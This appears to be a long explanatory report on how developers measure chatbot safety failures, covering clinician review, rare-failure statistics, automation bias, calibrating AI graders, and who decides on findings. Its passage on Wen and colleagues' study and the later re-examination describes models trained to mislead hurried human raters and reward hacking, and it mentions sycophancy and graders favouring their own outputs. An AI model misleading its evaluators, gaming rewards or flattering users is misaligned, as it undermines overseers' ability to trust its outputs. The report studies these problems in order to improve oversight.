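The company followed five steps. It mapped the possible harms, then measured them with tests, real conversations and user research. Outside mental-health and safety experts then reviewed its definitions and policies. Next, it trained the model further and changed the product, for example by expanding access to crisis hotlines. Finally, it measured again to check whether the changes had worked and what still needed improvement. Its rubrics, which it calls taxonomies, were detailed guides to the properties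 of sensitive conversations and to desired and undesired responses.

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners took part, from a pool of nearly 300 clinicians who have practised in 60 countries. Each did one or more jobs, such as writing ideal responses, analysing the model's responses, rating their safety and advising on the general approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to compare the new version of GPT-5, which OpenAI had deployed on 3 October, with earlier models.

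OpenAI published three kinds of result, which are easy to confuse.

| Measure | Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' ratings: fall in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o | 39% (677 responses) | 52% (630) | 42% (507) |
| Automated scores: responses that met OpenAI's standard, previous GPT-5 → new GPT-5 | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |
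| Estimate from production traffic: fall in responses below the standard | 65% | 65% | About 80% |

The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the traffic estimates are relative to the 15 August version of GPT-5. The clinicians rated responses in challenging conversations, and the automated tests used cases that OpenAI had chosen because models were likely to fail them. A score of 92% on those tests therefore doesn't mean that 8% of such conversations in real use go badly. The traffic estimates do cover real use, but they depend on software finding the right conversations. OpenAI also didn't publish the underlying rates, so a 65% fall could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

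All three measures improved in all three areas, which is good evidence that the model got better by OpenAI's standard. The improvements are weaker evidence that the standard is right, because the same taxonomies guided the training and defined success in the automated tests and the traffic estimates. Clinicians who had not helped to shape the model's behaviour would have provided a more independent check.

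The clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. OpenAI calls this fair reliability but didn't publish a kappa, which would depend on how often the clinicians called responses undesired. Kappa would be 0.42–0.54 if each clinician called half of the responses undesired, but 0.09–0.28 if each called only a fifth undesired.

If every response had a correct verdict and clinicians erred independently, 74% agreement would mean that each was wrong about 15% of the time. A majority of three would be wrong only about 6% of the time, which is a good reason to pay for a third opinion. Random errors also make improvements look smaller. If clinicians misjudged 15% of responses, whether the response was good or bad, a true fall in bad responses from 40% to 10% would appear as a fall from 43% to 22%. That is a 49% reduction instead of the true 75%. The clinicians' figures may therefore understate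 the improvement, but this reasoning doesn't apply if they disagree about what good care looks like.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) deals with requests that may seem harmless on their own but are concerning in light of what the user wrote earlier, perhaps in a different conversation. OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that it keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious concerns. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create them, how much earlier context to include and how long the model should consider it.

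In OpenAI's internal tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In tests that spanned several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. These results come from simulated high-risk cases, and the announcement includes no new clinician ratings, agreement figures or estimates from traffic, so they don't measure how much safer real conversations became. The announcement also shows that reviewers may need a user's history to judge a single reply, which makes the work slower and more intrusive.

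### Finding failures that almost never happen

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or one in 10,000. If a developer reviews n random messages, the chance that none of them is such a message is

(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

For n = 10,000, this is about 37%, so the developer could pay people to read 10,000 messages and still have a 37% chance of not seeing a single relevant one. They would have to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the model handles nine out of ten relevant messages well, bad responses are ten times rarer than relevant messages, and reviewers would have to read about 300,000 messages to have the same chance of seeing a bad response.

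If reviewers find no failures in n randomly sampled responses, the developer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. This limit comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability of seeing no failures when the true rate is p, equal to 0.05 and solving for p. For 1,800 responses, the limit is one in 600, so a service that produces 100 million responses a day could still have more than 160,000 failures a day. The rule applies only to random samples, so a good result on hand-picked test cases doesn't show that failures are similarly rare in traffic.

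Developers therefore use software to find rare cases before people review them. If a million messages include 100 real cases, a filter with 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would flag about 80 of those cases, along with about 1,000 other messages.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Other messages | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 998,920 | 1,000,000 |

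Only about 7% of the flagged messages are real cases. Flagging still saves reviewers a lot of reading, since they find 80 cases by reading 1,080 messages instead of a million. But counting flags as cases would overestimate the problem elevenfold. OpenAI makes the same point with a medical test for a disease that affects one in 10,000 people, and accepts some false alarms to detect more real cases. High specificity keeps the workload manageable. If it fell to 99%, reviewers would have to read about 10,000 flagged messages to find the same 80 cases.

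The 20 missed cases are harder to count. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 unflagged messages and find no real cases. By the 3/n rule, up to one in 1,000 unflagged messages could still be a real case, so there could be about 1,000 missed cases instead of 20. To show that there are fewer than 100, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 messages and still find none.

A check that takes less work is to search the same traffic another way, such as through user complaints. If this turns up 50 real cases and the filter had flagged 40 of them, the filter's sensitivity is about 80%. The estimate is too high if both methods miss the same people, such as users who describe their distress indirectly or in a language the software handles badly.

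### What reviewers miss

Reviewers often miss failures in the outputs they read, which the arithmetic so far has not taken into account. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians failed to correct two thirds of these faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 missed each one, and only one physician corrected all four. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

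Reviewers have done better on other tasks. Fox and colleagues cite one study in which clinicians found 50.4% of omissions with the source document beside them, and another in which twelve radiologists caught between 42% and 92% of missing words. A review that finds no failures is weaker evidence when reviewers miss many of them. If they catch only a third, as in Biro's experiment, zero recorded failures in n responses puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 9/n instead of 3/n.

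One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better with wrong suggestions, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

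Training doesn't remove the bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The physicians given recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 14 percentage points lower than those given unaltered ones.

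Warnings about specific answers seem to help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial in which 72 physicians with AI training worked on six cases, again with errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating from three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. But the other models may make the same error as ChatGPT, and a green light would then make it more convincing.

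A simpler precaution is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's. Amoei and colleagues want clinicians to do this, and an independent second clinician to settle disagreements. Someone reviewing a chatbot's answer could similarly read the user's question and write down what a good answer must contain before reading the model's. This takes longer, so it probably makes most sense for experts and serious cases.

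Suggested verdicts can also sway reviewers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations on subjective questions. It found that AI suggestions didn't make people faster, but did make them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. When the researchers used those labels to evaluate the model, its score on some categories rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer that asks people to approve an AI grader's verdicts can therefore end up measuring the grader's agreement with itself. For human labels to correct the grader's estimates, people have to produce them without seeing the grader's answers.

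A model could also learn to produce errors that reviewers miss. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models using rewards based on human preferences. They gave people 3–10 minutes to judge whether answers were correct. After the training, the models were no better at the tasks, but their answers were more convincing. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% for questions about long stories and 18.3% for programming problems.

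Later work casts doubt on the cause. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts), Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll examined the study's code and found that the training software had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model, the program that scored the answers, was never given the stories, so it could reward answers only for sounding right. In the one setting they reran, with a newer model and the full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking (raising the reward signal without doing what it was meant to measure) disappeared. They didn't repeat the human study, and they still consider the risk plausible. The 2024 result is therefore poor evidence about how much ordinary training teaches models to mislead, but better evidence that hurried people approve wrong answers.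 The bug also shows that a judge without the material needed to check an answer can reward it just for sounding right.

### Time, knowledge and trainers who use AI

Careful review is slow: if two people each spend ten minutes on each of 1,800 responses, the work takes 600 hours. Cutting the limit to three minutes saves 420 of them. The developer sees that saving in its budget immediately, but won't notice the extra errors unless it has mixed in cases with known faults. A fixed limit most affects the review of long conversations, where OpenAI found some of the warning signs hardest to recognise. Tiredness also matters. Amoei and colleagues cite a survey of 6,695 physicians in which burnout and fatigue were each associated with self-reported major errors.

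Trainers also need a way to decline tasks they can't judge. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI output more as it becomes harder to verify. A trainer who knows no contract law but has to rate an answer about it will probably rate how confident and well organised it sounds. If the developer pays only for completed ratings, trainers lose money by declining, so they have a reason to guess, and the developer can't tell those guesses from other ratings.

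Workers can also finish quickly by asking a chatbot. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed AI-generated responses. The true share is probably higher, since researchers with more experience of such studies reported AI-generated responses more often. The most common signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion, each mentioned by 28 of the 44. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted to using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

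*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) points out that methods for detecting AI-written text don't suit annotation, where the worker supplies only a label, which gives far fewer clues than a paragraph. It proposes scoring workers on the information their labels contain beyond what a language model's labels would provide. Without a check like this, if trainers copy from the same chatbot, the developer may mistake their unusually high agreement for a sign of quality.

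*Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) studied how people rate distress in online posts. The researchers prohibited AI use, blocked known browser agents and flagged participants who selected and copied text. They also hid three attention checks among every 30 posts, each telling the participant which label to choose, and excluded anyone who failed two. Such checks catch people who aren't reading, but an AI model could easily follow the instructions. The researchers acknowledge that no procedure can rule out AI use entirely.

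Turnover can also change the measured failure rate even when the model stays the same, because new trainers may read the rubric more strictly or leniently than the people they replace. To detect this, a developer can include some previously judged outputs in every new batch. If the verdicts on those outputs shift, at least part of the change in the failure rate comes from the reviewers.

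## Using other AI models to grade and criticise outputs

Expert review in healthcare, law or finance commonly costs several dollars per item, while an AI grader costs cents, according to *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026). Developers can therefore have AI graders read all the traffic that privacy rules allow, but to interpret the verdicts they need to know how often the graders are wrong.

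### From an output to a flag

An AI grader is usually an ordinary language model with a grading prompt. Software fills the prompt with the user's request, the response, the rubric and sometimes the earlier conversation or a source document. The prompt also sets a fixed format for the verdict so that other software can read it. For example, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a grader to check whether a revised answer had dealt with a user's complaint. They prompted it to summarise in one sentence what the user wanted, compare the old and new answers step by step, check for new errors, and give a score from 1 to 5 and a true-or-false verdict.

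For the nurse's question about a liver test, the rubric could ask whether the answer mentions age and sex. If the grader's verdict is no, the software puts the exchange in a physician's queue along with the grader's reasons. The queue should also include a random sample of responses that the grader passed. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing graders, left out such responses to save labour, and its annotators reviewed an AI agent's work only if a grader had flagged at least one error in it.

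An AI model can evaluate outputs in three ways. It can grade a response against a rubric, which lets a developer estimate a failure rate. It can compare two responses and choose the better one, which helps a developer choose between two versions of a model, although the chosen response may still be bad. It can also criticise a response by describing its faults, so that a person can check whether they are real.

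### Critics and review teams

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early critic model built by OpenAI. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then ranked critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a GPT-4 model to write critiques that would rank highly. Because the contractors knew where the bugs were, they could tell critiques that found one from those that only sounded thorough. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false reports.

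*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT wasn't suitable for practical use, and describes a later AI code reviewer from OpenAI that can search a whole code base and run code. By October 2025, it was checking every code change proposed inside OpenAI and more than 100,000 a day from outside. Programmers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. Many of the comments were evidently useful, but this figure doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

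The team deliberately let the reviewer miss some bugs in order to reduce false alarms, because programmers stop using a noisy tool. It wanted comments with a high expected value:

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(checking) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm),

where P is a probability and C is a cost. Suppose that finding a real bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment is then worth making if it has more than a 21% chance of being correct. If the bug would cost only five minutes, the comment isn't worth making even if it is certainly correct. In training, by contrast, Trębacz and colleagues would accept more false alarms to catch more errors, so they advise against using the same grader for both purposes.

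The best recent evidence on fact-checking by human-AI teams comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). An AI grader and several hundred online workers judged whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses were accurate. The grader searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its most common verdict served as its answer, and the share of runs that agreed with that verdict served as its confidence.

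| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One worker | 75.1% |
| Majority of several workers | 80.6% |
| AI grader | 87.7% |
| AI grader, with a majority of workers judging the 280 least certain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with search results and quoted evidence to help the workers | 91.3% |

The combination worked because the workers were right about 71.3% of the 280 uncertain sentences, while the grader was right about only 60.5%. Workers did better when they saw only the evidence the grader had found. When they also saw its reasoning and verdict, they tended to follow it even when it was wrong. In a later round, after the workers had more practice, seeing the evidence no longer helped, and seeing the grader's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than having no help.

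Even the best combination left about 170 wrong verdicts. The published figures imply that about 125 of these were on sentences the grader was confident about, which no worker checked. If a developer sends people only the uncertain cases, better reviewers can't reduce those errors.

### Calibrating a grader against human labels

As with any filter, the share of responses that a grader flags isn't the failure rate. To correct for this, a developer has people label a sample of responses without seeing the grader's verdicts, and uses their labels to measure the grader's sensitivity and specificity. The flagged rate is the sum of correct flags and false alarms:

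flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to 1978 work on using an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is.

Suppose a grader flags 8% of responses as bad, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The true rate of bad responses is then 0.03 / 0.75, or 4%. Out of 1,000 responses, the grader flags 32 bad ones and 48 good ones, and misses 8 bad ones.

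If specificity has fallen to 0.93 without the developer noticing, the same 8% flag rate means a true failure rate of 0.01 / 0.73, or about 1.4%, but the developer will still report 4%. If the true rate had stayed at 4%, the grader would flag 9.9% of responses, and the developer would calculate a failure rate of 6.6%. Engineers could spend weeks looking for a regression that never happened. Specificity might fall because the developer has updated the grader or users have started asking different questions.

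A small calibration sample causes similar uncertainty. If people label 400 responses as good and the grader passes 95% of them, its specificity could plausibly be from 0.93 to 0.97, so the true failure rate could be from 1.4% to 6.5%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, provide a confidence interval that accounts for errors in both the calibration and the flagged rate. They also show how to divide the labelling between good and bad responses. In this example, their rule calls for about six good responses for every bad one, because false alarms affect the estimate more than misses when failures are rare.

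Sometimes a developer can get a better estimate by ignoring the grader and counting the bad responses in a random sample that people have labelled. Lee and colleagues' analysis implies that the corrected estimate in this example would have about 2.4 times the variance of that count, even if the grader had read unlimited traffic. They also tested seven graders on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two answers. None was accurate enough for its corrected estimates to beat human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark.

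Human errors also affect the calibration. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a developer who treats imperfect human labels as the truth is measuring how well the grader agrees with the reviewers, not how often the grader is right. This is a serious limitation on tasks like OpenAI's mental-health ratings, where clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

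The formula is especially risky for comparing two models, such as the versions before and after a correction. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one grader, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points below Qwen in its raw verdicts. Correcting both scores with the same calibration widened that gap to 33 points (95% confidence interval: 19 to 49).

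The correction made the error worse because the grader was much better at judging Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a useless grader and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Developers should therefore calibrate a grader separately on each model they compare. Fiedler advises caution with any corrected estimate when the grader is as poor as this one was on Gemma's answers.

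### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference is a way to use a grader without having to know its sensitivity or specificity. The grader labels all the traffic, and people label a small random sample of it. In the version that Merad and colleagues recommend, the estimate is

human rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate in all traffic − grader's rate in the sample).

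The number λ determines how much the grader affects the estimate, and software chooses it to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the grader is useless, λ is close to 0 and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

Suppose people find that 4.5% of 1,000 sampled responses are bad. The grader flags 9% of the same sample but only 8% of all traffic, which suggests that the sample contains more bad responses than usual by chance. With λ at 0.4, the estimate is 4.5% + 0.4 × (8% − 9%), or 4.1%. The grader's false alarms raise both of its percentages by the same amount on average, so they cancel out in the subtraction.

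Merad and colleagues tested the method on 568 conversations that experts had already labelled. The experts considered the AI assistant's behaviour risky in 52.5% of them, while the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled 65.5% as risky. The researchers repeatedly hid all but 100 of the expert labels and estimated the rate by combining those 100 with the grader's labels. The method corrected the grader's bias and gave as good an estimate as 143 to 157 expert labels would have given without the grader, so a developer using it would need about a third fewer human labels.

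Prediction-powered inference needs a human-labelled sample from the same traffic as the machine labels. If a developer reuses last month's human labels after failures have become more common, the estimate will be wrong. Lee and colleagues show that the calibration formula still works in that case, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. The formula therefore suits a stable grader and a changing failure rate, while prediction-powered inference is safer if the grader may have changed and people can label new samples.

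Checking every week also increases the risk of a false alarm. If each check has a 5% chance of one, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%. Merad and colleagues' software uses wider limits that keep the total chance of a false alarm fixed however often the developer checks. As a result, it detects problems more slowly, especially after a long period without any, because it averages over the whole history. The method also needs at least about 50 human labels in each batch, and it doesn't help much with failures too rare to show up in the human sample.

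### The dispute over users' corrections

Researchers also use AI graders to decide whether a method improves models, so a poor grader can make a good method look bad. This possibility is central to a dispute about whether the corrections users type during conversations can improve a model.

Liu and colleagues found users' corrections to be a noisy learning signal. They took 1,000 conversations in which a user had responded negatively to an answer, and had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers for each, one from the original question alone and one that also used the old answer and the user's feedback. A reward model scored the answer written with feedback higher only 48% of the time when the reward model was also given the feedback, and 19% when it wasn't.

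They then trained two small models on each kind of answer. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 relatively easy questions, training on the answers that used feedback gave better results in three of four comparisons. On the longer and harder requests in WildBench, it gave worse results in all four. GPT-4 graded both benchmarks.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argued in September 2026 that the corrections are useful and the graders are at fault. They had two models revise 1,000 answers from real conversations, with and without the user's correction. One grader was given the correction in its prompt and decided whether each revision had fixed the problem. Another chose the better revision without being given the correction.

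| | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers repaired without the correction | 70% | 26% |
| Answers repaired with the correction | 89% | 53% |
| Cases where only the revision with the correction repaired the fault | 215 | 274 |
| Share of those cases in which the grader preferred the repaired answer | 34% | 54% |

The researchers attribute these wrong choices partly to style. Revisions made without the correction were more likely to improve tone or formatting than content, and the grader tended to prefer them.

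The weakness of this evidence is that a grader also decided which answers counted as repaired. When a person checked 63 of its verdicts on real conversations, agreement (kappa) was only 0.24, so some of the "wrong" choices may have been right. A revision written to satisfy a complaint also has an advantage on a test of whether it does so.

A separate experiment is more convincing. The researchers inserted errors into good answers to 500 difficult requests, so they knew what a repair had to fix. Human agreement with the grader's verdicts was 0.81. A model wrote corrections in the style of a user, and these raised Gemini 3 Flash's repair rate from 86% to 96%. But when only the revision made with the correction had repaired the error, the grader chose that revision just 55% of the time.

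Corrections therefore seem to contain information the model lacks, and a grader without that information is bad at judging whether it helped. But this can't fully explain Liu and colleagues' results, because their reward model showed no preference for the answers that used feedback, even when given the feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also didn't train a model on the corrections, so it is still unclear how much such training helps. In the meantime, developers should include the user's correction in the grader's prompt and have people check a sample of its verdicts on real conversations.

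### Shared errors and favouritism

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that a model is worse at grading answers to problems it can't solve. They had Gemini 3 Flash choose between Qwen's revisions of the deliberately damaged answers. It chose the repaired one in 88% of cases where it could fix the error without help, but in 72% of cases where it had needed the correction. A model that selects its own training examples would have the same weakness.

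Using a different model as the grader doesn't fully solve this, because models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that graders overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. When both models gave the same wrong answer, the grader marked it correct. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of grader. The two kinds of grader also made correlated errors, even with the vendors' higher-tier models.

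Extra graders are less useful when they make the same mistakes, as with human reviewers. Suppose each grader misses 20% of bad outputs, and half of those misses are outputs that every grader would pass. Then 10% of bad outputs will get through however many graders the developer adds.

AI graders can agree with each other and still miss errors. In a test reported in *CARGO* (2026), two AI annotators running on the same model checked 40 items with known errors or verdicts, and only one item needed a third opinion. The annotators were right about every item in three of the four categories. In the fourth, they caught only three of ten corrupted procedures, missing faults such as a deleted step, even though their guidelines included a worked example of this kind of failure. Software can find some shared errors without human labels by looking for contradictions in the models' answers, but *Decomposing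 and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that models that are wrong in a consistent way produce no contradictions.

Graders may also favour their own answers, but this bias is hard to measure. A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, and uncertainty on difficult questions can look like bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated the experiments of four prominent papers and found that such uncertainty accounted for, on average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

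AI graders still seem to show some bias towards their own outputs. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared how graders treated their own and other models' outputs, using a ratio in which values above 1 indicate self-preference. Among the texts most predictable to each grader, the ratio was 1.48 for a coding benchmark but only 1.03 for a health benchmark. Bias also increased with answer length on both benchmarks. Choosing a grader from another company should help, but *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that graders also favour models that merely behave like them.

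OpenAI's code reviewer uses the same underlying model that writes the code. Programmers acted on 46% of its comments on code written entirely by the model, compared with 53% for human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer works about as well on both. However, these percentages cover only the problems that the reviewer commented on, so they would not reflect any tendency of the model to overlook the same bugs when writing and reviewing.

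### What graders can replace

AI graders save much more work in finding failures than in measuring how common they are. In the calibration example, people reading flagged responses would find one bad response in every 2.5, compared with one in 25 if they read at random. But combining the grader's results with 1,000 human labels would measure the failure rate only about as precisely as 1,400 human labels alone.

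Developers can let AI graders do most of the initial reading, especially when the grader can check its verdict against evidence, for example by running code or looking up a quotation. Developers can also use graders to detect sudden changes in outputs between human reviews. Graders are less reliable when a response omits something important, or when the right verdict depends on what the user meant and the conversation doesn't make that clear.

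People still have to decide what the rubric should reward, and they have to label new random samples, especially after the model or the grader changes. Without those labels, a developer that sees the share of outputs the grader flags fall from 8% to 4% can't tell whether the model is making fewer mistakes or the grader is missing more of them.

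## Deciding when to act, who decides, and what the law requires

Reviewers and AI graders can establish that something is wrong, but someone still has to decide what to do about it. Practitioners complain that they have little guidance on this step. Rao and colleagues report that one participant in the NIST workshops said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Others asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, who was responsible for fixing incidents, and where to report a model's bad behaviour rather than an ordinary security flaw. Public databases of AI incidents offer no common standard, because each uses its own criteria.

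### From a finding to a decision

A developer can prepare for these decisions before any finding arrives. It needs a baseline (the normal value of whatever it measures) and a threshold for how far that value can move before someone must investigate. It also needs a severity scale, a named owner for each kind of finding, a deadline, and a record of what the owner decided.

Suppose complaints normally make up 1.0% of a chatbot's ratings, and the daily figure has a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. An alarm set at 1.2% would go off by chance about eight times a year, and one set at 1.3% about once every two years. The higher threshold wastes less of the engineers' time but misses more real faults, so it makes sense to set lower thresholds for measures of serious harm.

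The choice of baseline matters as much. If a developer compares each week with the previous four, it may never notice a slow decline. Complaints that rise by 2% a week almost triple in a year, but no single week looks very different from the month before it. Also comparing each week with a fixed period, such as the month after the last major release, would reveal the trend.

The owner of a finding should be one person with the authority to order a change, because members of a team can easily leave it to someone else. A deadline works best with a default action, such as restoring the previous checkpoint if nobody has decided by Friday. The record should include what people knew, what they chose and why, and what would make them reopen the case. A developer can then review the last 50 findings it dismissed and count how many turned out to be real.

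FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, recommends much of this in its *Human Feedback Loop for AI Systems*. It advises firms to assign clear roles, rank feedback by severity, frequency, potential impact and fit with strategic goals, and track each item to its outcome. It also treats a lasting fall in submissions as a warning sign, since people stop giving feedback when the effort seems to outweigh the effect. But it leaves each firm to choose its own thresholds and deadlines. Ranking by strategic goals is also risky, because a serious fault that costs a lot to fix and threatens no sales could stay at the bottom of the list.

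### Three findings in one week

Suppose a chatbot gives 10 million answers a day. Reviewers notice that it opens 8% of them with the same phrase. An AI grader checks a million randomly chosen answers and finds one in which the chatbot told a parent to give a child ten times the safe dose of a medicine. A pharmacist confirms the error. Complaints about coding answers have also risen from 1.0% to 1.3% of ratings, for no obvious reason.

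The severity of a fault should set a minimum response, whatever the fault's estimated frequency. Ranking such findings by frequency multiplied by harm can produce absurd priorities when the frequency is uncertain. If the stock phrase does 0.001 points of harm and the overdose 1,000, the phrase scores 800 a day, and the overdose scores 10,000 if it really occurs once in a million answers. But a single case in a million answers is statistically compatible with anything from about 0.25 to 56 cases a day, so the overdose could score anywhere from 250 to 56,000. At the low end, the developer would fix the stock phrase first.

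| Finding | Severity | Owner | Action and deadline | When to close the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase | Trivial | Product manager | Add to the next planned update | The phrase is rare in a new sample |
| Tenfold overdose | Grave | Head of safety, advised by the pharmacist | Block answers about children's doses within hours, and search for similar errors within a day | The pharmacist finds no errors in answers to many reworded questions |
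| More coding complaints | Unknown | Engineer on call | Compare versions, servers and settings within two days, then restore the previous version if the rise continues unexplained | Someone finds and removes the cause, or complaints stay at the baseline for two weeks |

The coding complaints are the hardest case because the developer needs more information before it can choose a correction, and an investigation without a deadline can take too long. In 2025, Anthropic took most of August to open an investigation into reports that turned out to be right. The default action of restoring the previous version makes delay less likely, but it can also bring back old faults. If one of those faults was dangerous, the default should be different, such as sending the question to a more senior person.

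### Fixed triggers or judgement

People set a fixed trigger before they know which release it will delay, so it is hard to dispute when a launch is near. An outsider can also check whether the company followed it. These are considerable advantages in an industry where, according to some workshop participants Rao and colleagues quote, companies "move fast and break things" even when the stakes are high.

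But a trigger covers only what someone thought to measure, and staff can learn to keep a number just below the threshold. Participants also worried about the "streetlight effect", the tendency to search where data are easiest to get. Case-by-case judgement can deal with new kinds of failure, such as the liver-test answers the Guardian found. But two managers may judge the same case differently, and both may be more lenient in the week before a launch.

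A trigger works best for making somebody investigate by a set time, and judgement works best for that person's choice of remedy. The investigator should be free to escalate a finding that hasn't reached the threshold, but should need a written reason and a colleague's agreement to dismiss one that has.

### When one expert objects

The same problem arises when an update's overall metrics look good but an experienced tester thinks something is wrong, as happened before OpenAI released its sycophantic update in 2025. One tester's doubt can reasonably outweigh thousands of measurements if those measurements don't cover the fault that worries the tester. For example, an update that makes 2% of answers more pleasant and 0.1% dangerous could easily raise the average rating.

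Suppose that 5% of updates have a serious hidden fault, and that the metrics look good for 95% of sound updates and 60% of faulty ones. When the metrics look good, the chance of a fault is

(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.95),

or about 3%. Now suppose that the tester objects to half of faulty updates and a tenth of sound ones, whatever the metrics show. After an objection, the chance of a fault is about 14%. If releasing a faulty update costs 20 times as much as a week's delay, and a week is long enough to find the fault, then the expected cost of releasing is nearly three times the cost of waiting. Without the objection, it would be only about two thirds of the cost of waiting, and the developer should go ahead.

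The tester would still be wrong about six times out of seven, so a company that judges its testers by how often they are right would discourage useful objections. Giving more testers a veto would also block more sound updates. If ten testers each object independently to a tenth of sound updates, at least one will object to 65% of them. A developer could limit this by giving a veto only to a few people, each in their own field, and letting each veto lapse after a week if nobody has found a concrete example of the fault. It could also let a senior manager override a veto, but only in writing.

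### Who has the information and who can act

Many people use a model through a company other than its developer. For example, a hospital might buy a note-writing assistant from a software firm that built it on another company's model. The hospital sees which notes its doctors correct but can't change the model's weights, and the developer, which can, may never learn about the corrections. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that developers don't know how people use their models unless the companies that deploy the models monitor that use and report it to them.

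Companies face legal and commercial obstacles to sharing activity logs and reporting incidents. Logs may contain personal data that a company can't share without consent, and developers often promise business customers that their data will stay private. A company that reports an incident may also expose itself to lawsuits or reveal trade secrets. Organisations also lack information about their own use of AI, because employees sometimes put work questions to AI services through their personal accounts.

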